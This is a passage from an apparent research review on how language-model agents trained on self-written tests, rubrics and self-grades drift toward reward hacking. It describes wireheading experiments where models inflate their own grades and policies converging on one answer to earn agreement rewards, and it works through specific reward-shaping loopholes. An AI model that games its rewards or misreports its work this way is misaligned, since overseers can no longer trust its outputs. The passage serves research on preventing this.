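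In one task, the agent had to handle a customer's credit card application. The agent's test listed the tools a solution could use but left out a harmless query for looking up past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the test rejected them all. Another test had to count the office items in a customer's order. Its list of keywords omitted headphones, so the test counted two items instead of three and rejected every valid solution.

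In eight of the 16 cases, the agent had checked its test only against solutions that met the unnecessary condition. For a bug in the web framework Django, the agent tried a repair in one file, saw it pass, and never tried the equally valid repair in another file. More trials in the first file wouldn't have exposed the problem. Neither would trials with bad solutions, because a test that rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason still gives the correct result.

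In the other eight cases, the agent submitted a test that had never accepted anything. In some of these, it had used up its allowance of 20 trial runs exploring the task. Agents used up the allowance more often when they reasoned more. Under one setup, GPT-6 Astra did so in 77 of 127 runs at high reasoning effort, up from 4, while its overall score barely changed.

Yin and colleagues chose these 16 tests to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is. The two causes call for different remedies. Zhou and colleagues' filter would discard a test that rejects everything, because the example solution has to pass. It would keep the Django test, because the test author's own solution passed and the bad solutions failed. An agent trained on such tests would learn that only one style of repair counts, which would make its work more repetitive. Yin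 and colleagues suggest testing each condition with a solution that changes something the task leaves open, but they haven't tried this.

### Skill without a reward for leniency

In both studies, the model that wrote the tests got no reward when they were passed. Zhou and colleagues used a fixed copy of Llama to write the tasks and trained only the model that attempted them, and Yin and colleagues did no training. Their results therefore measure how well models write tests when they have no incentive to make them easy to pass. Yin and colleagues found that the tests were strict, but tests might not stay strict if the model were rewarded for passing them. Such a reward also can't explain the lenient tests in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

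Suppose an agent repairs the payment module correctly in 20% of attempts, writes its own test each time, and receives a reward of 1 if the test passes. Its average reward would be 0 with tests that reject everything, 0.2 with accurate tests, and 1 with tests that accept everything. These averages suggest that training might first improve the tests by moving the agent away from ones that reject everything, but then push it past accurate tests towards ones that accept everything.

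A developer who tracked only the share of valid solutions the tests accept would see progress throughout training. Running hidden cases like those in VerifierBench at intervals would show when the tests start to get worse, because the share of invalid solutions they accept would begin to rise.

### Rubrics and the cheapest criterion

For tasks such as giving medical advice, a rubric replaces the test, and a language model usually judges whether the answer meets each criterion. Good rubrics are also hard to write. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that models asked to write one directly may leave out essential criteria or specify them incompletely. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example from a set of questions that the evidence can't settle. Under a model-written rubric, an answer that asserted a probability of exactly 0.0% earned 64 points more than the honest answer.

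Even a rubric with sensible criteria can encourage bad answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces this to the usual practice of adding the criteria up. If criterion $i$ has positive weight $w_i$ and the policy meets it with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A policy gains the same amount from one more point of $p_i$ whether that point is hard or easy to achieve. When a parent asks about a baby's fever, deciding correctly whether the baby needs urgent care takes clinical judgment, while reminding the parent to give fluids takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, a policy can raise its reward most easily by adding the reminder first, then every other easy item on the list. It loses only one item's worth of points if it misses the decision about urgent care.

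Because this argument is about the reward, the paper could test it before training anything. It took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and measured how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer moved the reward by about 1 point, which is a rough measure of the noise. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its key recommendation, name one rubric item and still score higher than before.

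After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of criteria it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to assess whether the answer suited the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply about the feverish baby was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

One remedy is to group related criteria and give a reward only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Meeting an easy criterion then adds less reward on average if the policy often fails the others in its group. For example, if the policy makes the right decision about urgent care only 10% of the time, a reminder about fluids in the same group adds a tenth of the reward it would if the decision were always right. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to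 34.9, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The policy can make up for failing one group by meeting another.

The policy in this experiment didn't write its rubrics, which came from an existing dataset. The same was true of the model that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Even when they used a more accurate judge during training, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that reward an answer for including something.

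A policy that writes its own rubric could choose easy-to-meet criteria from the start and reuse them. *Rubric Dropout* points out that when a generic criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, one trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, earns credit on all of them.

### When the policy writes its own rubric

*Think-with-Rubrics* comes closest to directly examining whether agents can write reliable tests for their own milestones. For each prompt, the policy makes eight attempts, each with its own rubric, and a separate model judges the answers. An attempt with easy criteria can therefore beat one with demanding criteria.

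To discourage this, the developers added a reward for writing about ten criteria. For a rubric with $n$ criteria in a readable format, it is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{|n-10|}{5}\right).$$

The policy therefore earns none of this reward for a rubric of three trivial criteria, but it can still earn all of it for a rubric of ten.

The paper compares versions of an 8-billion-parameter model rewarded for meeting different rubrics. It measures how well they follow instructions on three benchmarks. It also gives their rubrics to another model and measures how accurately that model then picks the better responses in a standard test set.

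| Rubric that earned the reward | Instruction-following score | Accuracy of a judge using the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 53.22 | 71.74 |
| Reference rubric from a dataset | 56.81 | 74.55 |
| The model's own rubric | 57.17 | 68.13 |
| Both | 57.88 | 73.63 |

Rewarding the model only for meeting its own rubric improved its answers about as much as using the reference rubric did, so there was no collapse. But its rubrics became less useful to another judge, with the largest declines on questions about staying on topic, safety and factual accuracy. Early drift towards easy criteria would look like this, but the accuracy figures can't show whether the criteria became easier or just less clear. The best results also came after only about 90 training steps, so a longer run without the reference rubric would be more informative.

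Other systems give the policy less control than their names suggest. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a model graded its own medical answers but did not set the criteria, which physicians had written for the HealthBench benchmark.

### Rewarding a rubric for telling answers apart

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, had one model write both rubrics and answers but rewarded the two jobs differently. The model earns nothing for writing a rubric that its answers can meet. It earns reward when its rubric helps a small, fixed judge give a better answer $a^+$ a higher score than a worse answer $a^-$. With scores between 0 and 1, the reward for a rubric $r$ on question $q$ is

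$$0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+)-J(q,r,a^-)\big]+0.3\,F(r),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise.

If the only criterion is "written in English", both answers meet it and the rubric gets a reward of 0.3, all of it for format. A rubric that leads the judge to score the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.3 gets 0.72. When the model trains on answering, the judge scores all eight answers to a question with the same rubric, so an easy rubric gives none of them an advantage.

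The rubrics did become more specific. The share of criteria that were only labels, with no description of what to check, fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The share that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One mathematics criterion, for example, required the answer to give a maximum area of 144. A weak judge can check such an answer by comparing numbers, but the rubric writer has to solve the problem correctly, because a wrong number in the rubric would lead the judge to reward wrong answers.

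A more basic difficulty is deciding which answer is better without asking anyone. Li and colleagues mainly treat the model's current answer as better than one from earlier in training. This works while the model is improving. But if its answers have only become longer, a rubric that favours length will separate new answers from old ones well, and training on that rubric will make them longer still. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that such feedback loops can arise whenever the rubric and the policy change together.

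Li and colleagues' results show no sign of a general collapse. Their model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a model trained with rubrics from an untrained copy. But two coding benchmarks account for the entire lead. On AlpacaEval, the open-ended benchmark in the set, their model scored lower, 42.2% against 45.9%. Developers need rubrics most for open-ended answers, so the evidence that this method improves on ordinary model-written rubrics is weaker than the average suggests.

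Their experiments also complicate the results from *Think-with-Rubrics*. An ordinary reward model, which gives a score without any rubric, picked out preferred responses with 86.4% accuracy, compared with 46.0% for their rubrics. Yet the policy trained on it averaged only 59.7% on the twelve benchmarks. A fall in the accuracy of a judge using a model's rubrics may therefore be weak evidence of how useful those rubrics are for training.

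### Credit for content that isn't there

A specific rubric helps only if the judge applies it properly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for points that a judge awards even though the required content is missing. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ by region, but the judge still awards the point.

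Researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, still awarded the point in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the stronger model deleted only generic remarks, the judges awarded the point in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered the pass rate, but by far less than it should have. A policy rewarded by such a judge could often meet demanding criteria with vague answers, so it wouldn't need to write easy criteria.

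As part of their remedy, Fan and Yoon rewrite criteria during training. If the policy keeps earning points for vague remarks under "considers the patient's location", a model can propose "asks for the patient's location" instead. The policy's answers show which criteria need revision, but the reward those answers would earn does not affect whether a revision is accepted. The new wording must bring verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a separate panel of judges, and a further review must confirm that it keeps the original requirement.

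This process revised 45.2% of the criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench. Keeping the criteria's wording and weights fixed lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the benchmark's hardest questions by 3.17 points, from 13.02 to 9.85. Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

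## What happens when the policy grades its own success?

A policy that grades its own work can improve for a time, but its grades often become less accurate. This happens most directly when the grade is the reward. Developers have had more success when they also trained the policy's grading against outside evidence.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write answers, grade them and learn from the grades. They first trained it to write and grade answers, using 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 sample gradings that agreed with human rankings.

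In each round, a separate model wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, graded every answer three times from 0 to 5, and averaged the grades. The answers with the highest and lowest averages formed a pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the policy more likely to write the higher-graded answer and less likely to write the other.

Before any self-rewarding, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions with GPT-4 as judge. It won 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. It also got better at grading, ranking 81.7% of answer pairs the same way people did, up from 78.7%, although the training included no further grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better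 at grading.

This setup gives the policy little incentive to grade leniently. A policy that gave every answer a 5 would produce no preference pairs, because the training discards ties. DPO also trains the policy only on its answers, not on its grades, so no update directly reinforces a generous grade.

The answers could still drift towards whatever the grader scored highly. Their average length more than doubled over two rounds of self-rewarding, and Yuan and colleagues note that length correlates with estimated quality, so some of the measured gain may come from longer answers. Mathematics improved much less than other subjects. The researchers ran only these two rounds and expected the gains to level off.

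Later work found that they do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its AlpacaEval win rate climbed from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth, but on Arena-Hard, another set of instructions, its score peaked in the third round and then slipped. Meanwhile, an outside judge saw the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers shrink to a ninth of its original size. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO update is proportional to

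$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l),$$

the difference between the changes in weights that would make each answer more likely. As the two answers become alike, the terms cancel and the policy stops learning. Taking many of the rejected answers from the original model kept them clearly worse. With that change, and with preferred answers from a slightly more trained copy, the win rate reached 29.4% for about the same computing cost.

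This kind of saturation can happen without cheating, because a policy has little left to learn from ranking its answers when the worst are nearly as good as the best. But the policy's own judgment was also a limit, since replacing it with a 13-billion-parameter outside judge improved the results further.

### Why a top grade beats honest work

When an agent's reward is the grade it gives itself, it can gain reward by inflating the grade. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) defines it as manipulating the process that measures reward instead of doing the task, and treats it as a special case of reward hacking. An agent that circles for points in a boat race exploits a scoring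 system that is working as built, while a wireheading agent would write the score itself.

Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is the best policy under three assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent can take an action $a_w$ that earns 1, whatever the state of its work. Honest work earns, on average, at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.

Suppose each later reward counts for $\gamma$ times the one before it, where $\gamma$ is below 1. An agent that takes $a_w$ at every step earns

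$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step, and then does whatever pays best, earns at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The first total exceeds the second by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0.$$

With $r_{\text{task}}=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, for example, permanent top grades are worth 10, and a single honest step lowers the total to at most 9.2.

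A language model that grades itself meets these assumptions because its action consists of an answer $y$ and a grade $g$, its reward is $g$, and it can write "1" after any answer. The lemma implies that the answer's quality doesn't affect the reward, not that the answer will be bad. A good summary and a page of nonsense both earn 1 when followed by a top grade. The lemma describes only the best policy and doesn't show whether ordinary training would find it.

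### Five hundred rounds of self-grading

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. A program scored each summary with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, the update compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards.

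The experiment had three reward conditions. In the control condition, the model gave an answer and received the external score as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the reward was still the external score. In the self-grade condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summarization, the self-grading Llama soon earned a reward of about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Grade inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. On film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, the self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20.

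Models in both grading conditions answered the same prompts and graded themselves in the same way, so the extra 0.37 of inflation must come from letting the grade set the reward. Without the honest condition for comparison, a critic could attribute all 0.92 to the ordinary overconfidence of language models.

The 0.55 is harder to interpret. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so a model that gives it a high grade isn't necessarily overconfident. The extra 0.37 also reflects both higher grades and worse summaries. If accuracy in the honest condition was about 0.20, as in the control, the average grade there was about 0.75. On that assumption, making the grade the reward raised the average grade by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

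Mistral behaved differently on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that more capable models may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct sum earned nothing beyond its grade, so a simpler explanation may be enough. Each update reinforced the answer together with the grade that followed it. While Mistral still graded correct sums higher than wrong ones, correct sums earned above-average rewards and training favoured them. Once every answer got the top grade, training no longer pushed accuracy in either direction. Mistral could probably do many single-digit sums before training, so the 75% doesn't show how much it learned.

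The experiment used small models, three short tasks and the simplest possible form of manipulation. Africa and Ting say that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might do it more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of how people use its grades could inflate them to influence its deployment, even if the grades earned no reward.

Training can also produce wireheading when honest work would yield more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO had a reward signal, modelled on satisfying a bodily need, that they could refill themselves. Its total was capped, and solving the task was the best policy in every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks, the agents still relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, doing worse than agents without the signal. So capping the reward for self-assessment below the reward for success may not be enough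 if the agent finds the self-assessment reward first.

### Agreement as a disguised self-grade

A policy can grade itself without writing explicit grades. A self-consistency reward, which was also used to train R-Zero's Solver, gives 1 to every attempt that matches the policy's most common answer. The policy can therefore raise its reward by giving the same answer more often.

Rewarding a model for giving its own most common answer can work well at first. Suppose the model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters its mistakes over many answers. The most common answer is then almost always the right one, so training pushes the success rate towards 100%. But if the model is right in 30% of attempts and makes one particular mistake in 50%, training pushes it towards making that mistake every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward drives the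 probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem. They used three sets of training problems and measured accuracy on separate competitions. On two of the sets, the model's accuracy roughly doubled and matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, the two models improved at a similar rate at first. The self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the other model's final accuracy, and then got worse.

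The model's reward jumped as its accuracy collapsed. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All 32 attempts earned full reward because they agreed. A longer run on one of the easier sets also collapsed.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid this collapse. They could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, which requires knowing the correct answers to those problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the model kept improving through three passes over them. They could also collect the original model's most common answers before training and keep them fixed as the training targets. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the answers continually.

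The last result suggests that the problem came from letting the policy change the answers used to grade it. The fixed answers came from the same model and included its mistakes, so training could still teach the policy wrong answers. But giving the same reply to every problem would match few of the fixed answers and earn little reward, because the policy could no longer change them.

The early gains also depend on what the model already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared several small models and found lasting improvement from this reward only in one that had trained extensively on mathematics. A general-purpose model improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. A Llama model that had failed to improve began to do so after they trained it on more mathematics and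 on worked reasoning. This fits the calculation above, in which a model needs to give the right answer more often than any one wrong answer.

### When checking is easier than producing

The best argument for self-grading is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still confirm that every row, column and box of a finished one contains each digit once. If a policy judges answers better than it writes them, its grades contain information that its answers don't yet reflect, and training on those grades can improve the answers.

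In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that judged its own answers to open-ended medical, scientific and research questions did nearly as well as copies trained with outside judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, where the reward is the log-probability the policy assigns to its own answer. This reward favours answers the policy is already likely to give, so it improves the work only if those are also the better answers.

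A model that checks answers better than it produces them may lose that advantage during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Zhou then had the model judge its own answers and used DPO to train it to prefer the ones it accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou instead used the correct answers to choose the preferred attempts, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the model did not become more lenient in judging.

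In Zhou's experiment, training changed the model's answers more than its judging. Zhou gave a frozen copy of the original judge wrong answers from before and after training, and it accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right, whereas Africa and Ting's models learned to give higher grades. So although training through comparisons, as Yuan and colleagues did, removes the direct reward for lenient grades, the policy can still learn to make mistakes that its judge misses.

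The model was able to check the answers, since it solved 93% of these problems itself when given room to reason. But when Zhou told it to recompute the answer before judging, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. Seeing the proposed answer first had evidently influenced its calculations. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to compare exactly, so it wouldn't apply directly to an essay or a large software project.

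Zhou's setup also made the problem unusually severe. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct can't exceed the share that are wrong, so it can reach 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy but at most 10 for one with 90%. When the same model could reason before answering, it reached 84% accuracy and the gap was 9 points. Three of five runs with a different model showed significant inflation, and the other two showed none. The risk is greatest on problems near the limit of a policy's ability, where developers would also most like to do without outside answers.

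### Paying for an honest grade

Developers can also reward a policy for grading itself accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no compiler can check. They had noticed that when their model wrote and graded a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

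They trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score $s$. For a prediction $s'$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

This rule let the verifier invent the faults it listed in a bad proof, as long as it correctly gave the proof 0. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's reports too, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on those scores to check that the listed faults were real and justified the grade. After the meta-verifier's score became part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's predicted scores for proofs stayed the same.

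The policy then learned to write a proof, an analysis of it and a grade $s'$ for it. If its output has the right format, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the trained verifier's score for the proof and $m$ is the meta-verifier's score for the analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, so that $m=1$, the possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy grades itself 0 | Policy grades itself 0.5 | Policy grades itself 1 |
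|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

In Africa and Ting's self-grade condition, every entry in the last column would be 1. With the rewards shown, a policy that rates a worthless proof as perfect earns nothing, and one that reports the failure earns 0.24. Repairing the proof earns far more, so the policy has an incentive to look for faults before it finishes. The verifier also scores the proof separately from the policy's analysis, which matters because a policy can learn to insert praise of its own work to sway a judge, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes.

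The rule can reward a self-grade that hides the policy's uncertainty. Suppose the policy estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Leaving the analysis score aside, the grading term averages 0.6 of its maximum for a self-grade of 1, 0.5 for a self-grade of 0.5 and 0.4 for a self-grade of 0. The policy therefore does best by claiming a perfect proof. The reward trains it to report the more likely score, which is less useful than reporting its confidence.

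The finished model wrote and checked its own proofs, often refining them over many attempts. Human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. These results are much stronger evidence than a rising self-grade because the experts were outside the training loop. The model also assessed its own work well. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 of its own checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real faults in its work.

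Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the 0.24 term, so it's unclear how much the term contributed to the success. The prompt may also have helped, because in it they told the model that the worst response was a wrong solution presented as correct, and that cheating would be penalized.

The system also relied less on outside evidence as training went on. In the last two rounds, it labelled new proofs automatically by verifying each one many times and using meta-verification to confirm any reported faults. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues find that systems improve most when they learn from formal proof checkers and least when they rely on unaided self-assessment. DeepSeekMath-V2 started between those extremes, with a verifier trained on human scores, and moved towards self-assessment as automatic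 labels replaced those scores. Two rounds are too few to show how long its grades would stay accurate without new human scores.

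## Can a different payment rule remove the incentive?

A better reward rule can remove the incentive to set easy milestones while still letting the policy choose its own, but only if the policy can't alter how the final outcome is measured. HiPER and HIPIF avoid the problem by giving no reward for subgoals. Most self-play systems reward proposers according to the solve rate, and Bailey and colleagues blame this for the drift towards artificially complex problems. Developers could instead subtract each milestone reward later, reward proposers for the solver's progress, or use a bonus formula from the economics of factory planning.

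### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of extra rewards to the form of those rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Klassen (2016) describes one such failure in seminar slides of the same title about their paper. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

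Their remedy is *potential-based shaping*. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how much progress the agent has made. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ pays

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, a step forward earns exactly what a step back costs. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, each potential in between is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, which leaves

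$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose the agent repairing the payment module gains 0.1 of potential for every milestone it reaches, and there is no discounting. It names ten files as milestones and collects 0.1 for reading each one, or 1 in total. The trainer sets the potential at the end of every attempt to 0, so the last step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and the ten milestones add nothing overall. The padded plan described earlier fixed only 10% of bugs but earned 0.6 because it included five guaranteed milestones. Under this rule it would earn 0.1, and the direct plan would still earn 0.4.

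The zero at the end matters. If the agent could finish with its potential at 1, it would keep the whole payment.

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of payment never changes which policy is best, even if the potentials are poorly chosen. They also proved that no other form of extra payment can guarantee this in every environment. Klassen notes in slides that every policy's value under the shaped reward is its original value minus the potential of the starting state. If the starting state is fixed, the shaped and original rewards therefore rank all policies identically, which is one of the few cases that are unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

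The cancellation can also remove the benefit of milestones. Basic GRPO compares whole attempts, so shaping rewards that add up to the same total in every attempt don't change its advantages. Shaping can help only methods that give credit to individual steps, such as PPO.

### When the agent chooses the subgoal

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* applies the idea to subgoals in ordinary language. A language model rates how close the agent is to its current subgoal $g$, and the rating becomes a potential $\Phi(s,g)$. If $J$ is the policy's expected reward from the task itself, the paper gives the total as

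$$J-\Phi(s_0,g_0).$$

In the paper, a separate planner writes the first subgoal $g_0$, so the policy can't influence the second term. If the policy writes $g_0$, it can raise its total by choosing a subgoal that makes the starting point look worthless.

For example, one of the agent's plans might begin with "reproduce the double charge". The customer's complaint already lists the steps, so the model rates the start at 0.5. This plan fixes the bug 40% of the time, so its average total is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Another plan begins with "rewrite the module in another language", for which the model rates the start at 0. This plan fixes the bug only 10% of the time, but its average total is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, so training favours it over the first.

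The trainer can close this loophole by treating the choice of subgoal as the first step of the attempt. The state before that choice has a fixed potential of 0. Choosing "reproduce the double charge" then earns 0.5, which cancels the −0.5, and the totals become 0.4 and 0.1.

A second loophole appears when the agent changes subgoals. After each action, the paper's algorithm scores the new state under the old subgoal, even if that action completed it. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start of each subgoal and 0.1 on completion. The agent earns 0.1 for completing "read the README". The algorithm then calculates the next reward from the new subgoal's starting potential, which is 0, so it never subtracts the 0.1. Ten such subgoals earn the agent 1, the same as under an ordinary milestone reward.

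The paper's proof assumes that the payments cancel, but in this algorithm they cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. To restore the guarantee, the trainer has to score the new state under the new subgoal. The agent then loses whatever it gained by completing a subgoal when it moves on to the next one.

The potentials may change during training, for example if the model that rates progress is still learning. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proves that the best policy stays the same as long as the trainer uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. Suppose a state has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, the model then lowers it to 1, and the next state has a potential of 4. The agent should receive 4 − 3 = 1. A trainer that used the old state's new potential would give 4 − 1 = 3, and no later step would cancel the extra 2.

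Devlin and Kudenko's proof also requires that the leftover potential not depend on the agent's next action. That condition fails when the action is choosing the subgoal and the potential depends on the choice, so the first loophole needs a separate fix.

The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping then preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Shaping could therefore lead a proposer and a solver with separate rewards to settle into a different relationship, even though it gives neither a new incentive.

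### The best policy can still be hard to find

Shaping can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko trained agents to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Some agents received a random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a square, and others received potentials that tended to draw them away from the goal. All of them eventually learned the 41-step route, but took longer than agents without shaping.

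The maze was small enough for the agents to try every move from every square many times. A language-model agent can't try every possible command in a code repository, so misleading potentials could keep it from ever finding the best policy during training.

Potentials based on a model's subgoals might well be misleading. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* includes an audit in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model planned 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The model's plans averaged 8 subgoals, while the human-written reference plans averaged about 3.6. They covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals, and an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the reference.

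Some of these mismatches come from differences in wording. The audit counted a match when at least half of a reference subgoal's main words appeared in the model's version, and the model often wrote low-level instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall" where the reference had "go to the key". The model wasn't rewarded for writing longer plans, so a high count of unnecessary subgoals doesn't by itself show that training encouraged padding.

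In a small trial, an agent that followed such plans found a key and opened a door in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for PPO without a planner. The program that checked subgoals looked for phrases such as "pick up X". It never marked any of the planner's subgoals as complete, so the agent spent every attempt on the first one. With only three short runs per method, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers switched shaping off for this trial because having the model rate every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. They tested the shaping rule only on a three-state problem, where potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the reward left the best policy unchanged.

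### Paying a proposer for the solver's progress

When agents write whole tasks, developers can reward them for how much practising those tasks helps with other problems. A contrived task that doesn't help then earns no reward, however much it lowers the solve rate.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR on this principle. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and collected competition mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model, the teacher, wrote sets of 64 questions with answers. Another copy, the student, trained on a set for 10 steps and then attempted 64 of the hard problems. The teacher's reward for a set $X$ was the gain in accuracy,

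$$R(X)=\text{Acc}(\text{student trained on }X)-\text{Acc}(\text{student before}).$$

The student then returned to its earlier weights before the next set. When the average reward over three rounds passed 0.01, the student trained on the best set became the new starting point, so the teacher had to find questions that helped a better student. The teacher never saw the hard problems, so it couldn't copy them.

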